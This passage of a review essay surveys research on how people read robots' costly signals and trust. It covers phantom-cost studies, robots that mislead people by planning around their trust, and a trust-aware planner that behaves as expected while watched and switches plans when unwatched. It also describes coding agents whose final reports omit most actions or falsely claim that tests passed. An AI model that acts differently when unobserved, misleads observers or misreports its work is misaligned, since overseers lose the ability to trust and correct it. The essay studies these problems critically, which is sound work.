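The parameter θ measures how much the person trusts the signal, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (taking it at face value). Below a certain θ, provably no signal can change what the person does. If a caretaker who is 75% confident of the robot's good intent sees it lock the door, a full update raises that confidence to 100%. With θ = 0.8 it rises only to 95%, and the caretaker still stops the robot. Reaching 98.5% takes a θ of about 0.94. A lock that would convince a perfect reasoner therefore fails to convince a caretaker who has modest doubts about whether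 it is permanent.

The paper's application is a self-driving car that nudges forward at a junction to make another driver more careful. In simulation, this eliminated collisions, but the other drivers were simulated too. Peng and colleagues also warn that drivers would learn to ignore a car that nudged every time. People could likewise learn to ignore a robot that backs away from every door in the building.

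### When generosity looks like a trap

Signalling theory assumes that the receiver understands why the signal is costly. People often have to guess, and an unexplained sacrifice can look like a swindle. Psychologists call the hidden drawbacks that people imagine in such cases phantom costs. According to the theory, this happens when people expect someone to act out of self-interest, the person doesn't, and nobody gives a good enough reason.

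Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, tested whether this happens with robots. A young man or a small humanoid robot called Nao offered people a cookie, explaining that it was left over from a meal with friends. In half the cases he or it also offered $2 to anyone who ate it. The researchers showed pictures of the scene to 466 Americans online and staged it for 224 people at a New Zealand university, who didn't know they were in a study. These are the shares who accepted:

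| Who made the offer | Cookie | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, online | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, online | 53% | 40% |
| Person, face to face | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, face to face | 61% | 30% |

Adding money made the offer less attractive in all four settings. Online, the $2 raised agreement that the robot had hidden reasons from 2.8 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and agreement that the man did from 3.3 to 5.1. People suspected the robot of an ulterior motive, though somewhat less than they suspected the man. The face-to-face figures in the table leave out the 388 passers-by who noticed the robot and walked on, compared with 17 for the man. The people who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious or trusting.

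A robot that drives across a building to lock itself out of a room is making a similar unexplained sacrifice. The comparison is loose, because the caretaker gets no offer to accept or refuse. Still, it suggests why a costly signal might backfire. The effort that makes the lock convincing to an economist may also make a caretaker wonder what the robot is up to.

People don't always act on their suspicions. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025), 855 people imagined buying a used car listed at $31,500. A human or robot seller offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. The low price made people more suspicious of the car, the seller and the dealership's manager. It also made them more likely to buy, multiplying the odds by 2.8 with the human seller and by 7.5 with the robot. The saving of nearly $25,000 evidently outweighed their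 doubts, although nobody was spending real money. Likewise, a caretaker who lets a robot carry on may be suspicious of it but want the floor cleaned.

In the car study, people rated the robot seller as much less self-interested than the human seller, at 2.8 against 5.3 out of 7. Describing a seller as autonomous made people more suspicious of the seller. When a human seller followed the manager's rules, some suspicion moved to the manager, but the researchers found no such shift for the robot. Rani and colleagues' caretakers knew only that an unknown person had sent the robot. The robot's apparent lack of selfishness would have been little comfort, since that person could still be selfish.

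A more plausible explanation might make people less suspicious of a robot's intentions. In the cookie experiments, the robot claimed to have been eating with friends, an odd claim for a robot. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) repeated the online version with 292 people and asked how plausible the story was. Participants rated it 5.5 out of 7 when the man told it and 2.8 when the robot did. Those who found the story more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the speaker more and accepted the cookie more often.

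The title claims more than the design can show. The researchers measured plausibility but didn't vary it, and they asked about it after people had decided whether to eat the cookie. Someone who had already refused the cookie may have rated the robot's story implausible for that reason.

Rani and colleagues think explanations do little about suspected bad intent, but there is some reason to think that the content of an explanation matters. Plausibility was correlated with moral trust (whether the speaker seemed benevolent, sincere and ethical) as strongly as with trust in the speaker's competence. The people studied had no particular reason to fear the robot, so this correlation can't settle the matter for a caretaker who does. A cleaning robot that said it had locked the door to resist temptation would sound absurd, but if it said the building's insurer required it, the caretaker could believe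 that reason and check it.

People also judge an action by whether the actor seems to know how it looks. *Ignorance can be trustworthy* (2025) reports six studies, with 4,707 participants, about people who did or did not seem to know what others thought of them. Apparent self-awareness raised trust in those who behaved well and lowered it in those who behaved badly. Observers also saw the behaviour as more intentional when the actor seemed self-aware. The effect shrank when the actor had little control or the action hardly affected anyone else.

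If the same holds for robots, which the studies didn't test, facing the caretaker would make a robot look more deliberately considerate when it locks the door, but more deliberately threatening when it drives towards the valuables. Facing the caretaker is therefore risky, because the robot has to drive towards the valuables before it can reach the lock.

### Robots that plan around the observer's trust

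A robot can calculate how a person will interpret its actions and choose actions for the impression they make. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that this can produce misleading behaviour even when no one has programmed the robot to deceive. In the paper, a trusting human assumes that the robot acts as it would if the human already knew its goal, and so isn't trying to influence them.

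In the example, a robot and a human lay a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates a round and gets 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it. Each also loses points for effort. In each round, the robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the human loses 0.25 times the square of the number they carry. If the human knows these rules, the robot carries two plates each round and the human carries none. The robot scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the human scores 4.

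Now suppose the human doesn't know how hard the robot finds carrying. The robot brings one plate in the first round, and the trusting human concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two in the second. Three plates reach the table, so the robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the human scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2, half the human's previous score. A warier human, who allows for the possibility that the robot is acting to influence their beliefs, also carries two plates unless they already have good reason to think the robot finds carrying easy.

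Misleading people can also benefit them. In a simulation where a robot and a human pushed a table towards a goal, the robot began by pulling it the wrong way so that the human would think it didn't care and would take over. Both got better results than when the robot simply helped.

The researchers then had 10 people use a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials, the robot always helped. In the other five, it started by unbalancing the pole to get the person more involved. People did get more involved, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. Participants felt they understood both robots about equally well, but their agreement that the robot wanted the pole upright fell from 5.6 out of 7 for the robot that always helped to 3.5 for the one that first unbalanced the pole.

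Losey and Sadigh take this to mean that the robot successfully misled people. That is a little strong, because one of the two questions behind the score was whether the robot had a different objective from the participant's. The robot's objective was in part different, since it also earned reward for making the person work. The statistical test also seems to have counted each person's two answers separately. The result does suggest that people can feel sure about a robot's goal and still be wrong. A caretaker who watches a robot back away from the safe could make the same mistake.

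A robot can also plan around trust for an honest purpose. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) consider a supervisor whose map of a building is out of date. The robot can plan a more efficient route, but that route looks like a mistake on the supervisor's map, so a supervisor who is watching may stop the robot. The robot therefore takes the expected route until the supervisor trusts it enough to watch less, and then switches to the more efficient one.

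The planner works with a ladder of trust levels. At each level i the supervisor watches with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. A robot that does what the supervisor expects moves up a level. If it does something unexpected, then

P(trust rises) = 1 − ω(i)

P(trust stays the same) = ω(i) · p

P(trust falls) = ω(i) · (1 − p)

where p is higher the closer the plan comes to what the supervisor expected. Trust rises in the unwatched case because the supervisor sees only that the job got done. With four levels, the planner usually chose the expected route at the lower two and the robot's own route at the upper two.

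In the experiment, 79 students supervised a robot for ten rounds. They could watch it, or leave it alone and earn points by labelling images, at the risk of losing points if it failed. By the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 for the robot that planned this way, 0.55 for one that chose between the routes at random, and 0.39 for one that always took its own route. A robot that always took the expected route gained trust a little faster, but the combined cost of its travel and the supervisor's time averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the robot that planned this way.

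The size of that gap depends a good deal on the action costs the researchers set, since a single action involving rubble could cost as much as 245. The published t-value (9.63) is also about three times what the averages and spreads would give with one figure per person, so the researchers may have counted every round separately. The difference would probably still hold if each person were counted once.

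To the supervisor, a robot waiting for a chance to steal would look the same. Both robots do what the supervisor expects while watched and something else when unwatched. They differ only in whether the unexpected plan serves the supervisor, and the supervisor can't tell this from the early rounds. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues assume that the robot's understanding of the task is correct, so that complete trust does no harm, and they say that a robot should not encourage complete trust where its understanding might be wrong.

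A supervisor could protect against a dishonest version by always keeping some checks. But occasional checks deter a thief only if the thief would lose a lot by being caught. If the caretaker checks one visit in ten at random, a thief still gains on average from a theft worth 100 unless being caught would mean losing more than 900.

### Agents that nobody watches

Software agents make the problem harder because people often can't watch them act. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) points out that an agent with authority over someone's files or email acts while the user is away, so the user has to judge its conduct from a record that the agent largely produced. A summary written by the agent is a weak signal of good intent, since a false sentence is as easy to write as a true one.

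Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work such summaries report. They compared coding agents' final messages with automatic logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone scored about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

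By this measure, the reports left out about ten of every eleven actions, mostly because they were brief. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence such as "I updated all twelve files" could count for only one of the twelve. A low figure was therefore almost certain, and it doesn't mean that the agents were hiding the rest. Still, a user who reads only the summary sees very little of what happened. A thin report also gives little warning of trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher.

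When an agent did what it had said it would do, its report followed the log. The further it strayed from its plan, the more the order of events in its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't infer from this that the agents meant to mislead.

Some of the agents' claims were unsupported. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. The study gives no reliable rate for such errors because the language model that checked the claims produced ratings that agreed poorly with human coding and were biased in the agents' favor. Four-fifths of the sessions also came from one tool, Claude Code, so other agents may report differently.

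An agent's description of its own habits is also unreliable. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared what 14 models said they typically did with how they behaved on everyday tasks. In 96.4% of answers, the models said they openly admitted mistakes, but they did so 22.9% of the time. Their self-reports were not always flattering, since they often said they failed to check their results.

A software agent could still make a preemptive commitment by deleting its own password to the payments system before starting work, as long as it had no way to create another. The user could confirm the deletion from the system's access list, without relying on the agent's summary.
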